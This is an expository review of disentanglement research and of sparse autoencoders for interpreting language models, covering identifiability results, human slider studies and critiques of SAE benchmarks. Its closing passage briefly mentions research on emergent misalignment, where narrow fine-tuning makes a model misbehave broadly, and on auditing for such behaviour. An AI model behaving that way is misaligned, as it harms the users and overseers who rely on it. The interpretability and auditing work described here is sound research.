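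(variance of s − variance of b) / 2

which is −1.5 by day and 0.375 by night. Size and brightness are independent at both times, whereas u and v are not, so a learner that knows the time can tell the two codes apart.

Other researchers make an assumption about how the factors produce images instead of adding information about individual images. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume *local isometry*: a small step in the factors changes the image by an equally large amount, whichever factor moves. One classical algorithm can then recover the factors except for an unknown linear mixture. If the factors are sufficiently non-normal, another algorithm, independent component analysis (ICA), can undo the mixture. For example, if s and b are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, u reaches its maximum only when both are 1, and v must then be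 0. Knowing u thus reveals something about v, so only the unmixed code has independent entries. In the rotation example the variables are normal, so u and v are independent too, and ICA cannot tell the two codes apart.

Horan and colleagues proved that the combined method finds the factors, given unlimited data, and tested it on eight sets of realistic images with two factors each. On images of cats that differed in pose and fur colour, the average correlation between the true and recovered factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one ordinary autoencoder. This is a strong result for a method without labels, but the researchers made the images by varying two directions inside a generative model, and photographs of real cats differ in many more ways.

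Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes these assumptions. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) makes no assumptions about how the factors are distributed and instead restricts how they affect the image. Its strictest condition is that each factor affects a separate set of pixels. A weaker condition lets the sets overlap as long as no set contains another. Either condition, combined with some further ones, is enough to identify the factors, even if they are correlated.

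Simon and colleagues require instead that the factors change the image in perpendicular directions. If J_s is the list of changes in all pixel values when size increases slightly, and J_b is the same for brightness, the condition is

J_s · J_b = 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Together with a technical condition on how these directions vary, this identifies independent factors if at most one of them is normal. It also identifies correlated factors if every combination of their values can occur. Temperature and altitude would qualify, for example, because people can heat a room on a mountain. Two factors that always change together would not.

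Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained with a penalty for directions that were not perpendicular often recovered the factors almost perfectly. Models trained without the penalty failed to recover them, although they fitted the data equally well. The researchers present these results as a challenge to the claim that disentanglement without labels is impossible. The results are consistent with the theorem, which only rules out success without an inductive bias, because a preference for perpendicular directions is such a bias. The data were designed to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show that real factors behave this way.

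A white disc on a black background shows how strict these conditions are. Enlarging the disc slightly lightens the pixels at its edge, while brightening it lightens all of its pixels, including those at the edge. The pixels that size affects are therefore among those that brightness affects, which violates the weaker condition of Matthes and colleagues. The two directions are also not quite perpendicular, because both changes lighten the edge. A method that required perpendicular directions would have to use factors slightly different from size and brightness, the two that people have words for.

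The work by Simon and colleagues is more useful for explaining why VAEs sometimes succeed. The encoder adds separate random noise to each latent, and this makes some codes cheaper than others. Suppose the decoder needs the size to within 0.1 but the brightness only to within 0.5. If each latent has a variance of 1 over the whole dataset, its average cost works out at −ln σ. Separate latents for size and brightness then cost

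−ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = 3.0

With the mixed code, errors in both u and v affect the size, so both latents need a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cost is

−ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 = 4.6

At β = 4 this difference of 1.6 becomes 6.4, so raising β favors the separate code more strongly. If the decoder needed both factors with equal precision, the two codes would have the same penalty and neither would be favored.

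To test this explanation, Simon and colleagues replaced the separate noise in a β-VAE with a more flexible kind and kept the rest of the objective the same. On 3DShapes, the average DCI fell from 0.53 to 0.18 and MIG from 0.23 to 0.06. The more flexible model should have been better at making its latents independent, so the result is good evidence that the original model separated the factors because of its noise rather than because it made its latents independent.

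### New combinations

Researchers have hoped that disentanglement would bring benefits besides interpretability. A model with separate latents for shape and colour might handle a blue triangle after seeing only red triangles and blue squares. It might also need fewer examples to learn later tasks, because it has already separated the factors. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed, though they warned that few of their models were well disentangled.

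The models that Montero and colleagues trained with instructions do not have this weakness. For one test, the researchers removed all images with a square in the right half from dSprites. The training data still contained squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on both sides. When the trained models received a square on the right, they typically drew the wrong shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. Models that had never seen a blue or purple pill in 3DShapes usually drew a sphere of the right colour instead.

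The encoder had failed, and the decoder may also have been at fault, since it had never received such a code. The encoder placed the unfamiliar squares near codes it had used for other training images, so the squares' latents no longer matched the factors. An earlier study by Milton Montero and others had found that disentangled models still work when only one combination of all the factors is missing, which may explain why some researchers had reported success.

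These failures also matter for interpretability, because a person who has checked the latents on familiar images might read the code for a square on the right as "ellipse, right-hand side" and have no reason to doubt it. A DCI or MIG score describes only the combinations of factors on which it was measured, and a latent that represents shape in those combinations may represent something else in others.

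## Do people understand disentangled models better?

DCI and MIG measure how well a model separates the factors behind its data. Whether people find a model with high scores easier to understand depends partly on whether they think in terms of the same factors.

### Factors that nobody has a word for

Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, calls a representation interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the data would change the representation, and vice versa. For example, if one latent stands for the angle of a chair, most people can picture how the room would look if that latent changed by 90°. Whitney expects disentangled representations of ordinary images and sounds to be interpretable, because people are very good at working out what produced a picture or a sound and tend to think of those causes separately.

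With less familiar data, a disentangled latent may not be the easiest to interpret. Suppose a model of share prices has a latent that blends public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and guesses about whether the American central bank will raise interest rates. This blend might be the best and most independent variable for predicting prices, but most people would find three separate latents easier to read. The three ingredients influence one another, and price data alone may not show whether to count them as separate factors, which would make the blend entangled, or as one.

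Whitney's other example is deliberately absurd. In an imaginary set of videos, the hue of every pixel shifts from frame to frame, and it shifts more when the Arabic word for the object shown there is longer. The most disentangled representation would match this rule exactly. Whitney thinks people would understand more from a table that lists each object's English name and how much its colour changes.

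Ordinary colours raise the same problem. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, point out that a computer can store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and brightness (HSV), and that a model trained without labels has no information about which format people want. Darkening a pure yellow changes only the brightness in HSV, but both red and green in RGB. Adding green light to a greyish red until it turns yellowish green changes only the green value in RGB, but all three values in HSV. A painter would probably prefer HSV, and an engineer who builds screens RGB.

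Zhu and colleagues still think that human concepts all describe visually simple changes, and that a model could exploit this without labels. They took a model of 3DShapes in which one latent controlled wall colour and another controlled floor colour, and rotated the axes as in the earlier example with u and v. They then moved along a rotated axis in small steps, used a vision network to measure how different successive images looked, and added up the differences. The total was lowest when the axis controlled only one of the colours.

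They built a score on this idea and used it to rank 1,800 models of dSprites. The ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with DCI, or 0.72 among models that used more than four latents. This is encouraging because Locatello and colleagues had found no quantity computed without labels that was clearly related to scores like DCI. But the study used a network as a proxy for human vision and DCI as a proxy for human understanding.

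### Whose concepts?

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a representation is interpretable only to a particular person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. They distinguish the factors that produce the data from the concepts that a person uses to describe it. For instance, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by how red the apple is. They want the model's variables to be *aligned* with the person's concepts, so that a variable and a concept with the same name mean the same thing.

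They explain alignment with a thought experiment. A person has one knob for each of her concepts and can watch the model's latents while she turns them. If she turns the knob for size and sees which latent follows, she can name that latent "size". In the simplest case, where her concepts can vary separately, alignment sets two conditions for each latent that she is supposed to understand:

- The latent responds to only one knob.
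- As she turns that knob in one direction, the latent either always rises or always falls, apart from random noise.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the condition about a single knob is equivalent to disentanglement. The other condition is new, and an invented example shows why it matters. Here are two latents for an object that comes in six sizes:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
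| Latent P | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Latent Q | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Each latent determines the size exactly and responds to nothing else. Both therefore fit the definition of disentanglement that allows one latent per factor, and both get a perfect MIG score. But a person who sees Q rise from 2 to 3 to 4 would have to know that the object first grew from size 4 to size 6 and then shrank to size 1. Only P is aligned with her concept of size. A trained network is unlikely to shuffle sizes this badly, but doing so would not lower its usual scores.

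Alignment also makes sense of Whitney's share-price example, in which one latent blends public opinion, consumer confidence and interest rates. The latent is not aligned with the concepts of an analyst who treats these three separately, because it changes with each of them. A trader who thinks of the whole blend as "market mood" has a single concept that matches the latent, and may find it perfectly readable.

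People's concepts need not be independent. Someone who has watched a blacksmith knows that heating metal changes its colour, and would not recognise a model's "temperature" variable as temperature if it could rise without affecting the variable for colour. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend their definition to concepts that cause one another. They also let a group of latents represent a group of related concepts, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, if the person can follow how the two groups correspond. A group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably confuse someone.

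Naming the latents of an aligned model also takes little work. With ten yes-or-no concepts, changing each concept once is enough to find its latent. If the latents relate to the concepts in some arbitrary reversible way, working out the relation may take up to 2^10, or 1,024, labelled examples.

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a person may still misread an explanation made of aligned concepts, for example because it contains too much information. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect. A model that sorts apples by ripeness needs a variable that matches the person's idea of red, but it doesn't matter what the variable does for blue. They also distinguish alignment from faithfulness, since a post-hoc method can describe a model in familiar concepts that the model does not use.

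The framework is a better account of interpretability than disentanglement alone, but it is harder to apply. It requires labels from the person who will use the model, and labels from the internet or crowd workers may not match a specialist's concepts. It is also unclear in advance which relations between latents and concepts a person can follow. Marconato and colleagues say this depends on the person's knowledge and mental capacity, and that user studies can measure it.

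### Copying a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran such studies in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, with a task much like the thought experiment in reverse. Each participant saw two images that a model had generated from different codes. She had one slider for each latent of the first image, and the image changed as she moved them. She had to make it match the second image, and the screen showed how closely the two agreed. After 30 seconds without success, she could skip to the next pair.

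Ross and colleagues used two artificial datasets. One was dSprites, whose images vary in shape, rotation, size and two directions of position. They made the other, Sinelines, by adding a wave to a straight line:

height at time t = slope × t + intercept + amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase)

At least 90% of each curve's 64 points had to be within 0.5 of the target. The threshold on dSprites was also 90%, measured by how much the white areas overlapped.

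Each dataset had three models, each with five latents. The "ground-truth" model used the true factors as its latents, so it was disentangled by design. The plain autoencoder learned to compress and rebuild the data without the VAE's information penalty, and its latents were heavily entangled. The VAE's latents were entangled to a degree between these two. Fifteen people per dataset, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, tried all three models in random order, with five pairs for each model. They also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

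| Data | Model | DCI | Share of pairs matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

On both datasets, people matched more pairs with the more disentangled models. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they counted a difference as significant only if p < 0.00011. The differences between the autoencoder and the ground truth easily met this threshold, but those involving the VAE did not.

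The two VAEs have the same DCI, but people found the one for dSprites much harder to use. Three graduate students who tried the tasks while thinking aloud gave a likely reason. On Sinelines, one student quickly found the sliders for the line's slope and height, and only the wave remained confusing. On dSprites, two of the VAE's sliders moved the object diagonally, and the student who used it had to experiment with them. DCI measures how much a model mixes its factors, but some mixtures are harder for people to work with than others.

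The students' comments also suggest that the scores reflect understanding. With the ground-truth model of dSprites, one student named all five sliders during the first question. When the students did not understand a model, they moved sliders back and forth to see whether the agreement went up. This sometimes worked, but it was slow and taught them little about the latents.

In this part of the study, Ross and colleagues assumed that the ground-truth models were more interpretable than the autoencoders, and tested whether the task could detect the difference. The task could have failed this test, because people could have done equally badly with both kinds of model. But the ground-truth models were given the true factors, so the largest differences in the table do not show what a model gains by learning to disentangle without labels.

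### A quiz that favoured the entangled model

Ross and colleagues compared their task with a simpler quiz about one latent at a time. The participant saw an image or curve and had to say whether a certain latent was low, medium or high. To help her, the screen showed examples of each level, or rows of images in which only that latent changed. Different groups of 15 people took each version, answering ten questions per model. Guessing would give a score of 0.33. These are the shares of correct answers in the version with examples of each level:

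| Data | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

None of these differences passed the strict threshold, but on Sinelines the most entangled model scored highest on the quiz. One reason is that people could answer without understanding the model. They looked for the example that most resembled the curve in the question and chose its level. The autoencoder's examples of "high" and "low" were sometimes so uniform that this was very easy.

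Some questions about the ground-truth model were also nearly impossible to answer. A phase of 0.1 is low and a phase of 6.2 is high, but a wave repeats after 2π, or about 6.28, so the two curves look almost the same. Rotation in dSprites caused the same problem. If a wave has almost no amplitude, its frequency hardly affects the curve. At a low frequency, a change in amplitude can look like a change in slope.

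The phase latent shows that a factor can differ from a person's concept of it, even in a model with a perfect DCI score. The latent represents the factor exactly, but the two ends of its slider are far apart while the curves they produce look nearly the same. Storing the phase as a point on a circle would avoid this but would break the rule of one latent per factor. By moving the slider, a person can discover that the curve returns to where it began.

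The layout of the pictures mattered too. In the version with rows of images, people did poorly on the horizontal position of a dSprites shape, which changed along the row, but almost perfectly on its vertical position.

Participants didn't notice that they understood some models less than others. Those who took the Sinelines quiz with examples rated whether a latent made sense on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 3.73 for the autoencoder, 3.77 for the VAE and 3.73 for the ground truth. The quiz's failure shows that a test with human participants can produce a ranking that has little to do with understanding. It doesn't discredit every quiz, because Ross and colleagues deliberately left out features that they thought a good test needs, such as constant feedback.

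### Handwritten digits

The more important comparison used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true factors are unknown. Ross and colleagues recruited 105 people online and gave each person one model and seven pairs of images. This time, 75% agreement was enough, and people could skip a pair after 45 seconds.

They tested an autoencoder, a VAE, a β-TCVAE and InfoGAN, a different kind of generative model trained so that some of its latents can be recovered from the image. They also trained a semi-supervised β-TCVAE using the label of every digit. Users of this model could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with the sliders.

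| Model | Sliders | Share of pairs matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.71 | 4.4 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on artificial data also make models of real data more interpretable. Their results only partly support this. The plain VAE did no better than the autoencoder, and people found it slightly harder. Much of the best model's success came from the labels, because choosing the right digit is most of the task of copying one. In another think-aloud study, all ten students found this model easier to understand than the autoencoder, and all mentioned the button.

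That leaves the β-TCVAE result as the main evidence for disentanglement without labels. People using the β-TCVAE matched 24 percentage points more pairs than people using the autoencoder. But each model had 15 users, and scores varied widely within each group, so a standard test on these averages gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is much too high to meet the strict threshold.

People may also have done well with the β-TCVAE because matches were easier to find by chance. It reproduced unseen digits less accurately than the other models, so it probably generated a narrower range of images, and the targets came from that same range. Ross and colleagues reply that people did better with the semi-supervised model, even though it reproduced digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE. This reply is not very convincing, since only the semi-supervised model had the button.

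The students' comments are better evidence. Eight of the ten found the β-TCVAE easier to understand than the autoencoder. But the names they gave its sliders included "6-7" and "3-5-6", because some sliders turned one digit into another. People can describe such a change, but they wouldn't normally use it to describe handwriting. One student said that some of the β-TCVAE's sliders made sense although "there's not an agreed upon word" for what they did. With the semi-supervised model, several students independently gave a slider the same name, such as "thickness" or "rotation".

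Ross and colleagues also excluded online participants who failed to match any of the seven digits, partly because some had not noticed the buttons. They had to recruit 156 people to keep 105. They kept 88% of those who used the semi-supervised model with ten sliders, but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder with ten. Counting the excluded people as having matched nothing would lower the semi-supervised model's average from 0.71 to about 0.62, and the autoencoder's from 0.35 to about 0.15. Some of the excluded people may not have tried, but the exclusions probably made the autoencoder look better than it was.

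It is uncertain whether the advantage would hold in larger models. People seem to do almost as well with ten sliders as with five when using the semi-supervised model, but students reported that several of the ten did nothing, so they had fewer than ten latents to understand. In the think-aloud study, agreement with the statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant" was 3.6 out of 5 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten. Ross and colleagues suspect that a hundred latents would be too many for people to hold in working memory, unless they had to consider only a few at a time.

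The task also measures only one kind of understanding. A person who can turn a 3 into a thicker 3 knows what some latents do to the image. Participants didn't have to explain a classifier's decision or notice when it was wrong, as the radiologist would need to do. If a classifier used the latents as its inputs, knowing what they mean would help her, but she would still have to find out how the classifier combined them.

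### Sliders for photographs and tests of single units

Later studies with sliders have used more realistic images. *GANSlider* (2022) gave people sliders for an image generator, using directions that an automatic method had picked. It focused on the interface, especially on whether it helps to preview a slider's effect. In *GANravel* (2023), users disentangled directions themselves, so each person could adjust the controls to their own concepts, in keeping with the idea of alignment. The researchers report that participants succeeded in every task, but the participants rated their own success, and the ratings in Ross and colleagues' quiz give some reason for caution about such judgements.

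The largest of these human studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 single units in nine image classifiers. For each question, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images activated it more.

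None of these networks was trained for disentanglement, but there was reason to hope that larger ones would separate features without it. A small network may have to represent several features with the same units, while a large one can use a separate unit for each. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

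People answered about 80% of the questions correctly for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy did not improve with larger networks or more training data, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Real photographs helped participants more than artificial images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that developers will have to train networks explicitly for interpretability. This fits the results on MNIST, where people best understood the model whose designers had chosen a human concept for it to represent.

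Participants could reach 80% accuracy without understanding 80% of the units. The questions used the images that activated a unit most and least, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images. Participants could also succeed by matching pictures, as in the quiz about Sinelines. If a unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the examples would show both, and a participant would correctly choose a new picture of a car over one of a lake without finding a single meaning in the unit. So this kind of test could not settle the recent dispute between Cammarata and Nanda over how many units have one main meaning.

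## Does separating a language model's features after training make it understandable?

The units of language models can be as confusing as those of image classifiers. In one small model, a single unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which leave the trained model unchanged and rewrite its activations in terms of a much larger set of variables.

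### Three features in two units

A network with two units may seem to have room for only two features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more. Each feature gets its own direction in the activations, and the directions overlap. They call this superposition. Suppose a network stores three features at angles of 120° to one another:

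legal terms: (1, 0)

DNA sequences: (−0.5, 0.87)

Korean text: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit has a single meaning. The first is positive for legal terms and negative for both other features. A later layer can still read out a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction and adding up the results. For a text with legal terms only, this gives 1 for legal terms and −0.5 for each of the others. The negative values are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero.

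A patent on a gene may contain both legal terms and DNA sequences. The activations then add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which leaves the right two features at half their strength. If a text has all three features, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as for a text with none.

Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If three features each occur independently in 5% of texts, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of texts. If each occurs in half of texts, two or more occur together in half of them. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time,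 and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger networks have room for far more features. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results hold for real networks.

### How an SAE works

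An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long code z, and its decoder adds up one direction d for each entry of the code:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

E, e, c and the directions are adjustable numbers. Training chooses them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction x̂, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most entries of the code to zero.

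In the example with three features, an SAE could use the directions right, left, up and down. It would reconstruct a DNA text as 0.5 × left + 0.87 × up, with a penalty of 1.37λ. An SAE that used the three feature directions would reconstruct the same text as 1 × the DNA direction, with a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the SAE that has found the network's features.

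Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of each code, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Researchers call the entries latents. They also often call them features, which assumes that each entry matches something the model represents.

A β-VAE describes every image with a few latents, such as size and brightness, each of which is informative for nearly every image. An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, nearly all of them at zero for any given word. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) stress in *Towards Monosemanticity* that having more latents than units makes this a very different problem from that of earlier work on disentanglement. The SAE has to work out a long list of values from a short one, which is possible only because most values in the long list are zero.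 The purposes also differ, since a β-VAE is meant to find the factors behind the data, whereas an SAE is meant to find what an already trained model represents.

### From a one-layer model to Claude

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 units. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion of its activations. Many of the 4,096 latents they examined in detail were much easier to interpret than the units. In 2024 Adly Templeton and others applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and also steered the model by fixing a latent at a chosen value and passing the altered activations on to the later layers.

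Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful set of features. People should be able to tell what activates each feature. They should also be able to tell how changing it affects later layers, and this explanation should be consistent with the first. Together, the features should explain a significant part of what the layer does. The researchers took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also said they had not found a satisfactory metric for whether an SAE was working. Later researchers settled on several, and most of the recent criticism is about those metrics.

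### When the penalty favours the wrong latents

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE learn latents that differ from the network's features. Suppose a network stores "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). A text about a dog has both features, so its activations are (1, 1). An SAE with one latent per feature reproduces them by setting both latents to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dog latent points in the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reproduce the activations by itself with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The animal latent then stays at zero for dogs, although it is active for cats and horses.

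David Chanin and others named this problem feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one. Someone who interprets the general latent as "animal" will be right about almost every text that activates it, but will wrongly expect it to activate on texts about dogs.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot directly check how many of them an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each example. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

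When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about one in 16 examples and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

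This is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong latents, but the percentages may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic task would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Their artificial task is harder in another way, though, because its active features interfere with each other more. If 20 equally strong features with random directions are active in 100 dimensions, the interference when reading any one feature is typically about 0.44 times its strength. For 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, as in one of their experiments on a real model, it would be about 0.26 times.

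### SAEs that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, with a check similar in spirit to the one that randomises a network's weights to test saliency maps. They compared fully trained SAEs with three versions in which part of the SAE stayed random:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent keeps its random direction, and the encoder learns when to use it.
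- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

In the interpretability test, one language model described a latent after seeing up to 15 texts that strongly activated it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. The probing test measured how well the single best latent predicted a concept, such as whether a review is positive. In the editing test, the researchers moved latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changed the one fact and how well it preserved the others.

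In the interpretability test, the partly random SAEs scored up to 0.87 in the headline comparison, against 0.90 for the trained ones. These are other results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
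| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matched trained SAEs, so their claim that the baselines do is too strong. The frozen decoder came closest at probing but was poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder came closest at editing but was poor at probing. Across three layers of two language models, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

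The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. For a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine with a given feature is about 0.02. Training could therefore move the latents much closer to real features. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of 0.31, the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

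The frozen encoder's result is harder to dismiss. Its latents respond to random combinations of activations, but about 30% scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Chanin (2026) has since examined the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, running a standard set of them repeatedly on the same SAE and changing only the random seed. On single-latent probing, the scores of two individual runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Two other tests, which remove latents to weaken a chosen concept, could give lower scores the longer an SAE trained. When Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished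 them, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction.

The noise weakens both sides' evidence. When developers choose a new design because it scores slightly higher, the difference may be due to the random seed. And a test that can barely distinguish one trained SAE from another is poor evidence that trained and partly random SAEs are equally good.

### Features of the model or of the text?

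Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so these latents must reflect patterns in the text. Text is full of words and phrases that are rare but recur, and a random network's activations still carry information about them.

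Most replies to this result have been informal. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result but attributed it partly to the automatic labelling procedure. This explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt the labels that the same procedure gives to trained models.

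Two SAEs may also divide the same model differently. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. Patrick Leask and others concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis", meaning a single basic set of parts that make up the model. These results should not surprise anyone who doubts that a network has a single correct decomposition, but they are a problem for claims that a particular latent is *the* model's representation of something.

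*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence in the SAEs' favour, though from image models. Li paired each latent with the most similar one in an SAE trained from another seed, then removed each separately and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions.

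So this test separates trained SAEs from partly random ones, but the comparison is an easy one, because removing a random direction can hardly have the same effect as removing a learned one. An SAE trained on a *model* with random weights would be a harder comparison. The wide range of results also suggests that researchers should check individual latents before treating them as parts of the model.

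Even within one SAE, a latent may stop responding when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, common latents nearly always did. Among rare latents, active on roughly 0.5–5% of inputs, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the researchers raised k from 32 to 128, even though the reconstructions improved. A latent that barely makes it into the top k can drop out when a small change in wording lifts another latent above it. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time and those furthest from it less than 1% of the time, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the cutoff, though some of these latents may represent the wording itself and should change with it. Training the SAE to keep the original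 text's latents ranked above competing latents in the paraphrase partly fixed the problem, raising the share of rare latents that stayed active by about nine percentage points.

### Are SAEs useful anyway?

A latent can be useful without being one of the model's basic parts. One possible use is steering, in which a developer raises a latent's value to make the model write about a topic such as baseball. Zhengxuan Wu and others compared steering methods in *AxBench* (2025) and found that asking the model in the prompt worked best and that even simple methods outperformed SAEs.

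Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the latents had poor labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, but prompting still did better. The improvement is narrower than it appears, because they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags and tuned the strength of each one separately. They showed that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but a developer who needs a particular concept may not find it among them.

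The method also gives up part of the SAE's original appeal, which was that it needed no labels. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and others studied whether SAEs are useful for probing, and Chanin lists their study among those that cast doubt on SAEs compared with supervised methods. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic-interpretability team published its own negative results on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

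These comparisons are a fair test for a developer who knows which concept she wants. She can write a prompt or collect labelled examples, so she has little reason to search through 70,000 latents. The comparisons are much less informative about discovery, where nobody yet knows what to look for. In 2025, for example, researchers at OpenAI reported that "persona features" control emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour can use a list of candidate latents even if many are spurious, provided that she tests them by intervening on the model.

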